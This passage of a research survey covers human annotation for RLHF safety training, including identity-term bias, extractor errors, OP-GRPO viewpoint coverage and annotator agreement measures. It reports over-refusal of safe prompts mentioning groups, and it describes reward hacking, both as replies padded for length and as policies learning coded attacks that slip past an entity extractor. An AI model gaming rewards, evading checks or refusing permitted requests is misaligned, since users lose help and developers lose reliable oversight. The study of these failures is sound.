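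The simplest design gives the reward model the corrected parts as extra input, such as "target: the Orvani; claim: endorsed", and trains it with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. But during policy optimisation, the reward model scores many replies that no annotator has seen. The extractor supplies the extra input for these replies uncorrected, so its errors directly affect the reward.

### Adding intents to safety labels

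Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of human-written intents in *Paved with True Intents*. They took an existing set of prompts labelled safe or harmful and kept those that a group of classifiers rated as having a 0.35 to 0.65 probability of harm. Six university students annotated the prompts, writing one sentence on what the user wanted and choosing one of four labels, from completely safe to completely harmful. They produced 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts, with a median time of 57 seconds per annotation. When reduced to safe or harmful, the new labels matched the original ones on only 72% of prompts.

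To measure how the annotations affected performance, Ferrao and colleagues had a large model write explanations for the labels and trained a smaller model on the explanations. They repeated this with different annotations, keeping the models, prompts and procedure the same. The mean F1 score was 0.800 with the original labels, 0.811 with the new human labels and 0.822 with the new labels plus the intents.

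So half of the gain came from relabelling, without intents. Both steps are small, and Ferrao and colleagues give no margin of error for them. The 0.822 may also be slightly too high, because it is the best score from a wider search over combinations of models and types of intent.

They also tried including intents in the reward. They used GRPO to train a model to write its reasoning, the user's intent and a label. The reward was a product of scores, so a wrong label made it zero. If the label was correct and the output had no format or length faults, the reward was 1 when a judge model rated the intent a good match for the human one, 0.5 for a decent match and 0.1 for a bad one. Mean F1 was 0.818 when the reward ignored the intent and 0.836 when it included it. The 95% intervals, 0.807–0.830 and 0.824–0.847, overlap slightly.

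These experiments trained classifiers to label users' prompts. None used human judgments to reward a model that writes replies, so the benefit for the full RLHF process is still a guess.

### When a group's name becomes a warning sign

The hardest case for any method that draws attention to entities is identity-term bias, in which a model learns to treat the mention of a group as a sign of harm. OpenAI's moderation classifier treated "all immigrants" this way, and a reward model can learn the same bias from flagged cases.

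Suppose annotators compare replies that name the Orvani with replies that don't, and prefer the replies without the name 80% of the time. A reward model that learned only the effect of the name would give it a reward of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. With β = 0.5, policy optimisation would then divide the odds of naming the Orvani by 16. A model that had named them in half of its replies on some topic would then name them in about 6%, and this drop would also affect replies about their history or their new bakery.

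The standard check is a counterfactual swap, which replaces one group's name with another's and changes nothing else. If "The Orvani opened a bakery" scores 0.4 and the same sentence about Norwegians scores 1.3, the name alone lowers the score by 0.9. Both sentences must answer the same prompt, because Bradley-Terry scores for different prompts aren't on a common scale. Extraction finds the words to swap.

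Some answers should change with the group, though. A question about the history of a group's persecution has different correct answers for different groups. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore sort prompt pairs into those where the group shouldn't affect the answer, those where it should, and those where either is acceptable. They admit that the sorting involves contestable value judgments. It would make sense to ask annotators for this judgment alongside the extracted entities.

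### The audit of Anthropic's dataset

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) looked for identity-term bias in Anthropic's 2022 helpful-and-harmless dataset by counting how often 50 identity terms appeared in the prompts. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless portion, where crowdworkers tried to provoke bad replies, while "old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpful portion.

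They then read about 4,200 of the replies that crowdworkers had chosen as more harmless. The model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request in only 11.8% of them. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to answer, for instance by misunderstanding the question or writing nonsense, and 43.7% were harmful but better than the alternative. These shares are approximate because the auditors did the reading themselves, with one person per reply.

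To see what models learn from this data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models with DPO. They trained one version of each model on the helpful portion, one on the full dataset, and one on the dataset without the prompts that contained any of the 50 terms. They then measured refusals on XSTest, which contains both safe prompts that look dangerous and unsafe prompts.

| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
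|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 | Identity terms removed | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia | Identity terms removed | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT | Identity terms removed | 21.4% | 59.3% |

For GPT-2 and OPT, removing the terms reduced refusals of safe prompts by a larger proportion than refusals of unsafe ones, which fits the idea that the models had linked group names with harm. With the terms removed, Pythia refused slightly more safe prompts and fewer unsafe ones, which doesn't fit that idea.

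For the swap test, the auditors put each of the 50 terms into the same 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination, making 2,500 prompts, and sampled 25 replies to each. The GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% of those with "older" and 30% of those with "young".

The exact refusal rates may be inaccurate because the auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also catches a model apologising because it didn't understand. They chose old models with no previous safety training so that any change would come from the dataset. This makes the cause clearer, but the results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current chatbots.

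Newer evidence suggests the problem hasn't gone away. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found significant differences in average reward between demographic groups in all eight leading reward models it tested. Averages can differ because the texts differ, so this is weaker evidence than a swap. Demir and colleagues used swaps, but only between female and male and between Black and white. They trained a small model on conversations that mentioned no people, then applied ordinary GRPO. The model's replies became more helpful, but the differences in how it treated the groups grew.

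GRPO can't correct this by itself because it compares replies only with others to the same prompt. Subtracting the group's average removes a bonus that every reply to a prompt receives, but not a preference for warm replies when the prompt mentions a woman and direct ones when it mentions a man. The most successful remedy that Demir and colleagues tried scores both sets of replies under the same prompt, after changing gendered or racial words in the replies to match the prompt. If replies written for women average 2.0 under the woman's prompt and adapted replies written for men average 1.2, the gap is 0.8, and training adds a penalty of half its square, 0.32. Training adds another penalty for the gap under the man's prompt.

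This gave the most even treatment in open-ended replies, as judged by other language models, with little loss of reward. But every remedy tested only slowed the growth of bias during training. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) intervenes earlier by limiting differences between groups when training the reward model.

### When the extractor is wrong

An extractor can miss a group. The target check in *HateXScore* looks up phrases in a list of protected groups, by default one from the United Nations, which might not include a small local group like the Orvani. An extractor can also find the right name but assign it the wrong role, for example by marking the Orvani as the target of Reply B. Annotators can correct both errors if they see the whole text, but they can't notice a missing group if they see only the extracted parts.

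Intents are harder still, because some writers disguise them. One prompt in the study by Ferrao and colleagues tells the chatbot to imagine it is a chemistry professor and describe how to make a hypothetical, supposedly harmless substance resembling a known poison. A model trained to imitate the human-written intents repeated the cover story and labelled the prompt safe. A correct intent doesn't guarantee a correct label either. When a user asked whether the chatbot was allowed to give instructions about illegal activities, two models wrote almost identical intents, but one labelled the prompt harmful and the other labelled it safe.

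The judge that compared intents for the reward also made mistakes. On 100 test cases, it agreed with a human expert 74% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 80% of the time. The expert would have kept 14 of the 50 intents that the judge rejected. In GRPO training, wrongly rejecting an intent cuts the reward for a correct label from 1 or 0.5 to 0.1.

Masking can reveal whether a model relies on the wrong words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes a safety classifier that can hide one token at a time and measure how far the unsafe score falls. If hiding "Orvani" in Reply A lowers the score more than hiding "behind the thefts", the classifier is probably reacting to the name. The paper warns against the common shortcut of inferring this from the model's attention, which can reflect a word's position or other irrelevant cues.

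Extractor errors do more damage in a reward than in a one-off analysis, because policy optimisation favours attacks that the extractor misses. Suppose the reward subtracts 1 for each attack on a group that the extractor finds. "The Orvani are behind the thefts" loses a point, but "You know who is behind the thefts" loses nothing. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the probability of the coded version relative to the open one by e² ≈ 7.4. An extractor that rarely missed attacks before training could therefore miss many afterwards. Developers can catch this by having annotators read a random sample of new replies in which the extractor found no target.

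## Model-generated viewpoints: asking annotators about perspectives

Corrected entities show developers whom a text names and whom it harms, but not how those people would see the text, and perhaps none of the ten annotators is Orvani. To bring in those people's perspectives, developers can ask annotators about viewpoints written by a language model.

A model-generated viewpoint is a consideration that may bear on an annotator's verdict, such as the label "unsafe". It is a guess about what people think until somebody confirms it, whereas an annotator's own reason is evidence of what at least one person thinks.

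A viewpoint also differs from a simulated annotator, which is a language model told to label texts as if it belonged to some group. In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) had two models label posts for hate speech while playing people of different backgrounds. The assigned background changed the labels, but no combination of model and background was sensitive to every group. The labels also changed when the prompt included a made-up percentage of people who had called the post hateful. If developers count such labels as votes, errors in the labels directly affect the reward, whereas annotators can reject a poor viewpoint.

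### Three viewpoints on the forum post

A model might write these viewpoints on the summaries of the forum post:

| Who might hold it | Viewpoint |
|---|---|
| An Orvani shopkeeper | "People who read only the summary will think we are thieves." |
| A reader who wants a plain summary | "I asked what the post says. I can judge the evidence myself." |
| A resident whose bicycle disappeared | "The thefts were real, and the summary should say so." |

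Developers can ask annotators whether anyone holds each model-generated view, whether the view is reasonable, and whether the reply leaves it out. Annotators who aren't Orvani can only guess whether Orvani shopkeepers hold a given view, so developers should ask Orvani people the first question where possible.

People can find a view reasonable without sharing it. Suppose nine of the ten annotators call the plain-summary view reasonable. Then at least five of the six who voted for Reply B consider the main argument against that reply reasonable, which the 6–4 vote doesn't show.

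A missing view is a fault in some tasks but not in others. A summary should report the post, so it needn't include the shopkeeper's opinion, although her viewpoint helps annotators see the harm in Reply A. If the user had asked "Should the forum delete this post?", a reply that left out the views of people like her would be poor.

### Overton pluralism and ValuePrism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines Overton pluralism as the aim that a reply present all reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society accepts in public debate at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it.

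The same paper describes two other aims. Under steerable pluralism, a model takes on whichever perspective the user requests. Under distributional pluralism, the model's answers match the split of opinion in a population. If 70% of a town wanted the post deleted, a distributional model would recommend deletion in 70% of its replies, while an Overton-pluralistic model would set out the case for each side in every reply.

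Training a model to do this takes lists of reasonable views. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, built such a resource, called ValuePrism. They took 31,000 situations that people had typed into a public demo of an ethics model, and had GPT-4 write the values, rights and duties that bear on each. For "Telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it. The dataset contains 218,000 of these statements, about seven per situation. (Fu and colleagues give 218,000 as the number of situations, but it is the number of statements.)

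People reviewed 10% of the dataset. All three reviewers approved 91% of the statements they saw, and when asked to add anything missing, they did so 0.35% of the time.

### Measuring coverage against people's own views

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, took their viewpoints from people. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, scores a reply M(x) to a question x by

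coverage = (1 / |W(x)|) × Σ 1(y ∈ M(x)), summed over the views y in W(x)

W(x) is the set of distinct viewpoints on the question, and 1(…) equals 1 if the reply covers a given viewpoint and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the share of viewpoints covered.

To find the viewpoints, they recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each three of 60 questions. Participants wrote their own view, rated how well replies from eight models represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike. A reply counted as covering a group's viewpoint if the group rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average.

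The method found six viewpoints on gun control. A reply that covered only two of them, the call for stricter laws (held by 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by 5%), would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its number of supporters and would give the same reply 0.66. The weighted score penalizes a model only slightly for omitting the views of small minorities, which is a drawback when the minority is the group at risk.

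The eight models, all from 2025 or slightly earlier, averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted score. Coverage reached only 0.69 even when the best result from any model was used for each viewpoint. Models that people had judged politically neutral in an earlier study tended to cover fewer viewpoints, though the correlation was moderate and based on only seven models. A plausible explanation is that a bland centrist answer can look neutral while leaving out most people's views.

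Another benchmark, in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026), breaks natural online discussions into claims and checks how many a reply covers. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed. A user who mentions suspecting the Orvani may therefore get fewer opposing views.

### How OP-GRPO turns coverage into a reward

Fu and colleagues' method, OP-GRPO, trains a model to cover more views. They first cleaned the ValuePrism lists, about half of which contained duplicate views. A language model identified the duplicates and wrote extra views for lists with only three or four left, and people checked the additions. They then trained their own model to imitate 16,000 examples in a fixed format: a list of named perspectives followed by a summary for the user. The reward depends only on the list, but tests showed that the summaries improved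 too.

Scoring the list requires a way to tell whether two sentences express the same view. The similarity model turns each sentence into a vector and compares the vectors' directions. Fu and colleagues trained it on 15,328 triplets, each containing a view, a sentence with the same meaning and a sentence with a different one. Training brought the view's vector closer to that of the sentence with the same meaning than to that of the other sentence. A generated view can match a reference view if their similarity is at least 0.70.

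OP-GRPO matches generated views to references one to one, because several views could match the same reference if each went with its nearest. It masks frequent words from the prompt, since two views on the forum post may look alike just because both contain "forum" and "post". It pairs a view and a reference only if each is the other's closest match, removes both, and repeats until no good pair remains. In a test with reworded references, one-to-one matching raised the share of prompts with every match correct from 73% to 91%, and the special training raised it to 94%.

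The reward is the sum of three parts:

- **Coverage** is the share of reference views that the reply matches. It earns 0.3 if above zero but below 0.2, then 0.6 from 0.2, 0.9 from 0.4, 1.2 from 0.6 and 1.5 from 0.8.
- **Uniqueness** is the number of distinct views divided by the number of views in the reply. It earns 0.3 if every view is distinct, 0.2 if the ratio is above 0.8, 0.1 if it is above 0.6, and nothing otherwise.
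- **Format** earns up to 0.2 for correct layout, and loses 0.2 for near-duplicate lines, but can't fall below zero.

Suppose the prompt is "Should the forum delete this post?" and the model lists four views.

| Reference view | Generated view that matches it |
|---|---|
| Deletion protects Orvani residents from harassment | "Orvani families could face threats." |
| The poster has a right to free speech | "The poster has a right to speak." |
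| Moderators should apply one rule to everyone | "The forum should treat all posts alike." |
| Other residents can answer the accusation if it stays up | none |
| Theft victims need a place to discuss what happened | none |

The fourth generated view, "People should be free to say what they think", duplicates the second and is left unmatched because the free-speech reference already has a match. Coverage is 3/5, or 0.6, which adds 1.2 to the reward. The four generated views contain three distinct ideas, so uniqueness is 0.75, which adds 0.1. If the two free-speech views are similar enough to trigger the format penalty, the format reward is zero and the total is 1.3.

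Deleting the duplicate would raise the total to 1.7, and replacing it with a view that matches a fourth reference would raise it to 2.0. Suppose GRPO samples these three versions and a reply with only one view, which matches a reference and gets a reward of 1.1. The average is 1.525 and the standard deviation is 0.35, so the rewards 2.0, 1.7, 1.3 and 1.1 become 1.36, 0.50, −0.64 and −1.22. Training makes the first two replies more likely and the other two less likely.

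Because the top step starts at 0.8, a reply that covers four of five reference views gets the same reward as one that covers all five. The reward therefore does not train the model to add the missing view, even if that view is the shopkeeper's.

### Results against prompting and a modular system

Fu and colleagues compared OP-GRPO with models simply prompted to discuss several perspectives. They also compared it with Modular Pluralism, in which models trained on different communities' texts each comment on a question and another model merges the comments.

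| System | Score on ValuePrism views | Score on OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, OP-GRPO | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

For the first score, a separate model that checks whether one text implies another estimates the probability that a reply expresses the reference views. The score is the average of these probabilities, in percent. A trained model with 3 billion parameters scored higher than GPT-5.4, which is far larger.

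Without the uniqueness reward, replies kept getting longer during training. Fu and colleagues describe this as a form of reward hacking, because the model was raising its coverage by writing more instead of finding distinct views. But giving uniqueness the same weight as coverage cut the first score for the 3-billion-parameter model from 54.6 to 43.7 on questions with five reference views.

### Do viewpoints steer the annotators?

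Annotators who read a model's viewpoints may adopt them. This would be anchoring, in which people's later judgments shift towards information they saw early on. If it happens often, the human feedback will partly reflect the model's viewpoints.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested anchoring with 410 annotators, who tagged excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy. Some saw tags suggested by a language model. These annotators readily adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of tags. They worked no faster than annotators without suggestions, but felt more confident. Both groups failed basic comprehension questions about equally often, so such quality checks wouldn't have revealed the influence.

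When Schroeder and colleagues treated the assisted tags as the correct answers, the models' measured performance rose significantly. The same could happen in safety training. A reward model would seem to predict human judgment well when it was partly predicting another model's suggestions. (Such assistance can also raise agreement between annotators, a problem for the next section.)

Arguments can also sway people. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that seeing a model's rationale influenced how plausible people rated an answer. Reading a rationale is more like reading a viewpoint than seeing a suggested tag is. *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of news classification, also found that people relied more on a model when it gave explanations, but suggests that the effect might shrink if people could check claims or consider contradictory information. If so, showing several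 opposed viewpoints should be safer than showing one.

The evidence on whether annotators become less critical of model suggestions over time is mixed. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), annotators questioned a model's labels at first but grew comfortable with them, though only two people saw the labels. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students accepted about 70% of suggestions throughout, corrected many errors, and were more accurate than students without suggestions. Good suggestions can help when a tweet has a correct category. For the forum post, the dispute is partly about what a summary should do, so there is no correct answer for checking whether a viewpoint improved the annotators' judgment or only changed it.

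Developers could have annotators vote before and after seeing the viewpoints. If 6–4 becomes 8–2, two people have changed their minds, either because they hadn't thought of the shopkeeper or because the model's wording persuaded them. Varying the order of the viewpoints would help tell these explanations apart. The order contains no information about the case, so if votes depend on it across many cases, the presentation is influencing votes. Developers should also withhold the viewpoints from some annotators for comparison.

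### References written by a model

GPT-4 wrote most of the targets that Fu and colleagues call "human reference perspectives", and a second model wrote the rest. Poole-Dayan and colleagues criticise ValuePrism for having no basis in real human data.

The human review answers part of this criticism. Reviewers approved 91% of a sample, so most of the statements are probably sensible. The review is much weaker evidence about what the lists leave out. Sorensen and colleagues took the 0.35% rate of suggested additions as a sign that little was missing, but paid reviewers looking at a plausible list have little reason to do extra work, and anchoring would also lower the rate. In a second study, 613 annotators from varied backgrounds, all living in the United States, showed no significant differences between groups in how far they agreed with the statements.

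Sorensen and colleagues also trained a model on ValuePrism to score how relevant a value is to a situation. Its scores correlated at only 0.25 to 0.31 with the share of people who called the value relevant. They explain that the model had learned something closer to which values GPT-4 would write. Adding a second model as a check may not help much, since *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that models' annotations agreed more with one another than with human annotations.

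The OP-GRPO results allow a more direct test, because OvertonBench uses viewpoints from people. Compared with prompting, training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 73% on ValuePrism views and 27% on OvertonBench. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 72% and 10%. GPT-5.4 scored well below the trained 8-billion-parameter model on ValuePrism but slightly above it on OvertonBench. The two scores use different scales and questions, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but much of the improvement seems specific to GPT-4's way of listing values, with a smaller part carrying over to people's viewpoints.

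Even the OvertonBench scores came from an automatic judge. The judge's original instructions asked whether a person would feel represented by the whole reply, but Fu and colleagues changed them so that a reply scored well if it contained one clear perspective matching the person's view. The change suits models trained to write lists, and the scores can't be compared with the 0.35–0.41 above. Automatic judges can also misjudge particular models. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried one on their political questions, it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 0.33, compared with 0.23 from people's ratings. The gap between 0.428 and 0.441 is too small to mean much.

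Reference views from people also have limits. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a benchmark's window of reasonable views depends on who validates them. If ten annotators from outside the town approve the list for the forum post, the reward will reflect what outsiders find reasonable.

### When a list of viewpoints is unsafe

Overton pluralism suits questions on which reasonable people differ, but not a request such as "Write a letter that will frighten the Orvani into leaving". Presenting the case for sending the letter alongside the case against would make a threat look like a respectable option, and including a sample letter would itself be harmful. The shopkeeper's viewpoint can still help annotators judge the request, but the model should refuse to write the letter rather than survey opinions about it.

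OP-GRPO's reward has no term for harm. If the reply with three matched views and no duplicates, which scored 1.7, also included "Residents are right to frighten them off," its reward would stay at 1.7, because the new view matches no reference and repeats nothing. If the reference list had mistakenly included a similar view in place of one of the two unmatched references, adding the new view would raise the reward to 2.0.

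Sorensen and colleagues tested whether their system creates false balance by inventing a second side that no reasonable person would take. They wrote ten clearly bad situations and ten clearly good ones, and the system produced no support for the bad ones and no opposition to the good ones. They call this limited evidence. Even if the ten bad situations were a random sample, zero failures in ten would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

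A reply can discuss a crime without being harmful. One sample reply from OP-GRPO discusses stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed. It lists thirteen perspectives, including a duty to promote justice even by breaking the law. This discussion is harmless, and some readers may find it useful. If the user had asked how to get into the government's bank accounts, the instructions would be dangerous, and adding thirteen perspectives wouldn't reduce the danger. ValuePrism is poorly suited to teaching this difference, because it consists of actions to evaluate rather than requests to fulfil, and because Sorensen and colleagues deliberately cut toxic and sexually explicit situations to 5% of the data.

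A safer design would apply the safety policy first and reward coverage only on prompts that annotators had marked as open to several reasonable answers. It could also set the reward to zero whenever a reply broke the policy, so the version that endorses frightening the Orvani would fall from 1.7 to 0. Nobody appears to have tested this combination with OP-GRPO. If annotators applied the policy too broadly, the model might learn to avoid fair questions about the Orvani.

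Another problem is that the definition of a reasonable view includes any answer that a large part of the population would agree with. If most of the town wanted the Orvani gone, that view would count as reasonable, and annotators asked whether anyone holds it would correctly answer yes. The safety policy therefore needs a standard of reasonableness that doesn't depend on how many people agree, such as a rule against presenting threats to a group as a legitimate option.

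## Measuring annotator consistency

Six of the ten annotators called Reply A unsafe. Before developers turn that vote into a reward, they need to know whether different people would have voted the same way, whether the same ten would repeat their votes next week, and whether the annotators used "unsafe" as the safety policy defines it.

Inter-annotator agreement is how often different annotators give the same case the same label. Self-consistency is how often one annotator gives the same label to the same or equivalent cases. Validity is whether the label measures what it should.

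Labels can score perfectly on agreement and self-consistency and still be wrong. Suppose annotators have a short summary of the policy that tells them to look for insults and threats, and a post reads "We all know who is behind the thefts, and they start baking at six." The post contains neither, so all ten annotators call it safe and would do so again next week. But everyone in the town knows that the Orvani run the bakery, so the post breaks the full policy, which forbids accusing a group of crimes. Similarly, some chosen replies in Anthropic's 2022 data were harmless only because the model had failed to answer. Even if careful annotators agreed on all of those choices, a model wouldn't learn from the labels how to decline a dangerous request.

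Self-consistency helps explain disagreement between annotators. Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of comparisons. If each also repeats only 73% of their own earlier choices, unstable answers could account for all of the disagreement. If each repeats 95%, most of the disagreement is between stable opinions.

### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of texts to which two annotators give the same label. Suppose they label 100 texts as follows:

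| | Second says safe | Second says unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First says safe | 80 | 7 | 87 |
| First says unsafe | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The two annotators agreed on 85% of the texts, but mostly because both called nearly all of them safe. Of the 20 texts that at least one annotator called unsafe, both called five unsafe.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

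κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if they kept their own rates of "safe" and "unsafe" but labelled independently. Here both would say "safe" on 0.87 × 0.88 = 76.56% of texts and "unsafe" on 0.13 × 0.12 = 1.56%, for a total chance agreement of 78.12%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) = 0.31, which means the annotators achieved less than a third of the agreement possible beyond chance.

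Kappa is designed for two annotators who sort the same texts into categories. Its value depends on how common each category is. If the annotators had agreed on 43 safe and 42 unsafe texts and disagreed on the same 15, agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would be 0.70. Developers therefore can't fairly compare a kappa from flagged cases, many of which are harmful, with one from ordinary traffic. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to texts labeled by more than two annotators.

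Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between two labels on the same text. D_e is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole set. In the example, D_o is 0.15. Of the 200 labels, 25 are "unsafe", which gives a D_e of 0.22 and an alpha of 0.32. Alpha suits larger projects because it allows any number of annotators and missing labels, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. With squared differences, a disagreement between severities 1 and 3 counts four times as much as one between 1 and 2.

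An alpha of 0 means labels on the same text differ as much as labels on randomly chosen texts. A negative alpha means they differ more, which can happen when annotators read a rule in opposite ways or when one of them reverses the rating scale. If two people each call five of ten texts unsafe but give the same label to only two of the ten, alpha is −0.52.

A slightly negative alpha can also occur when a category is rare. Suppose two annotators each flag two texts out of 100, but never the same one. They agree on 96% of the texts, yet alpha is −0.02. Their labels share no information about which texts are unsafe, but the annotators don't systematically disagree.

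The intraclass correlation (ICC) fits numerical ratings, such as harm on a scale from 0 to 100. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between texts:

ICC = V_texts / (V_texts + V_rest)

Suppose the texts' average ratings have a variance of 400, and annotators' ratings of any one text also have a variance of 400. The ICC is 0.5 for a single rating. Averaging ten independent ratings divides the second variance by ten, so the ICC of the average is 400/440, or 0.91. A high ICC for averages is therefore compatible with a lot of disagreement between individuals, and a published ICC needs to specify which one it describes. (The next section covers psychiatrists' ratings, where one might expect training to produce agreement.)

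Some versions of the ICC are lower when one annotator rates every text ten points higher than a colleague, while others are unaffected by a constant shift. The shift does no harm if developers use the ratings only to rank replies within each annotator's own set.

### Agreement in published feedback data

Early RLHF projects reported modest agreement. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time, while Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time on average. If annotators choosing between two replies would agree 50% of the time by chance, these figures correspond to kappas of 0.46 and 0.26.

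Expertise explains some of the disagreement. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared highly educated staff who had several rounds of annotation training with people hired from the general public. Each group judged whether the first reply in 209 pairs was better than the second, the same or worse. Their verdicts matched on 70% of pairs and were opposite on 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group preferred a reply and the other rated the two the same. Leaving out "same" verdicts raised agreement to 77%. The prompts covered subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics, where many questions have a right answer, so the figures may not apply to safety judgments.

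Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge 85 pairs and found that it matched the experts on 64%. They present this as a drop from the 70% for humans, but the comparison is unfair because they picked the 85 pairs mainly for disagreement between the two human groups. On these pairs, GPT-4 sided with the public less often than with the experts, matching the external group on only 44%.

More detailed rules don't guarantee high agreement. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, built seven labelling tasks with long written guidelines. Ten professional annotators first tried about 50 examples per task, asked about unclear rules and received a revised guideline. Five of them then labelled each item independently. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.39 for a two-way judgment about disease and privacy to 0.84 for sorting billing scenarios into 31 categories. The tasks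 didn't involve preference comparisons, but the results suggest that the kind of judgment affects agreement more than the number of options does.

### Whether AI help makes labels more accurate

The highest percentages come from *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a dataset of 265,000 questions and answers with safety labels, whose annotators had help. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 label each answer first and explain its reasoning. More than 28 human annotators then saw the suggestion beside the answer and gave their own verdict. GPT-4 also inspected 20% of each finished batch, and the annotators had to redo the batch if fewer than 80% of the inspected labels passed. Human inspectors and researchers checked further samples.

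Agreement ranged from 82.3% between GPT-4 and the crowdworkers to 88.2% between the project manager and the researchers. Ji and colleagues say the joint process greatly improved consistency. But GPT-4 both suggested labels and helped decide which batches were acceptable. This would push people towards its judgments, right or wrong.

A simple calculation shows that agreement between annotators is not always a reliable measure of their accuracy. Suppose each text has a correct label, safe or unsafe, and two annotators working alone are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of texts. Now suppose a model suggests a label, and each annotator accepts it half of the time and otherwise judges alone.

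| Accuracy of the suggestions | Accuracy of each annotator | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 85% | 79% |
| 80% | 80% | 76% |
| 70% | 75% | 73% |

Agreement rises in every case with suggestions, even when the suggestions make the annotators less accurate, so a rise in agreement is not evidence of accuracy. The calculation also shows that suggestions from a good model help annotators, as they helped the students who labelled German tweets about Covid-19.

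In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, GPT-4 agreed with the researchers on 86.2% of cases, compared with 83.8% for the crowdworkers. If the researchers judged without looking at GPT-4's labels, its suggestions were probably good by their standards. A proper test would have experts label a random sample without seeing any suggestions, then compare their labels with those of assisted and unassisted annotators. For cases like the forum post, the experts would also have to record when the policy allows more than one answer. Otherwise, the test would measure only whether annotators share the experts' opinions.

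### Answers without a preference behind them

All these measures assume that an annotator has an opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, an ICML paper, that many RLHF annotations don't reflect a real opinion, and that developers should check whether they do before deciding how to combine votes. They draw on survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have answered out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

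Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of answer. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no preference. A person forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever stands out, so different wording can change it. For example, people choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% mortality rate. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing scale or careless reading. A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, although it may not be fully settled.

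Repeating questions can help tell these apart. For annotator *a* and a set X of repeated texts, the paper defines consistency over time as

Temp_a = (1 / |X|) × Σ 1(first answer = second answer), summed over the texts in X

For ratings out of 100, answers can count as equal if they are within, say, 15 points. Someone who guesses between two options will repeat an answer about half the time. If an annotator has a settled view on a share *k* of the texts and guesses on the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 0.80 would then mean settled views on 60% of texts. Consistency can also be checked by varying the wording or the order of the replies, or by looking for a coherent position across related texts.

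None of these checks detects annotators who interpret the question differently but consistently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting. The forum vote could have split for this reason. If the four dissenters think a good summary has no commentary, they will prefer Reply A every time, and their votes will be weak evidence of whether they think it is safe.

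### What the repeated ratings in PRISM show

The first test used PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar material rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of the 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent.

That figure is unreliable. Of the 136 pairs, 70 had identical prompts but different replies, which can deserve different ratings. An appendix also lists far more inconsistent pairs at the same similarity threshold: 24,138 of 43,933, or 55%. That larger count may include many more pairs with different replies.

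The best evidence is a subset of 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The researchers sorted these cases by hand:

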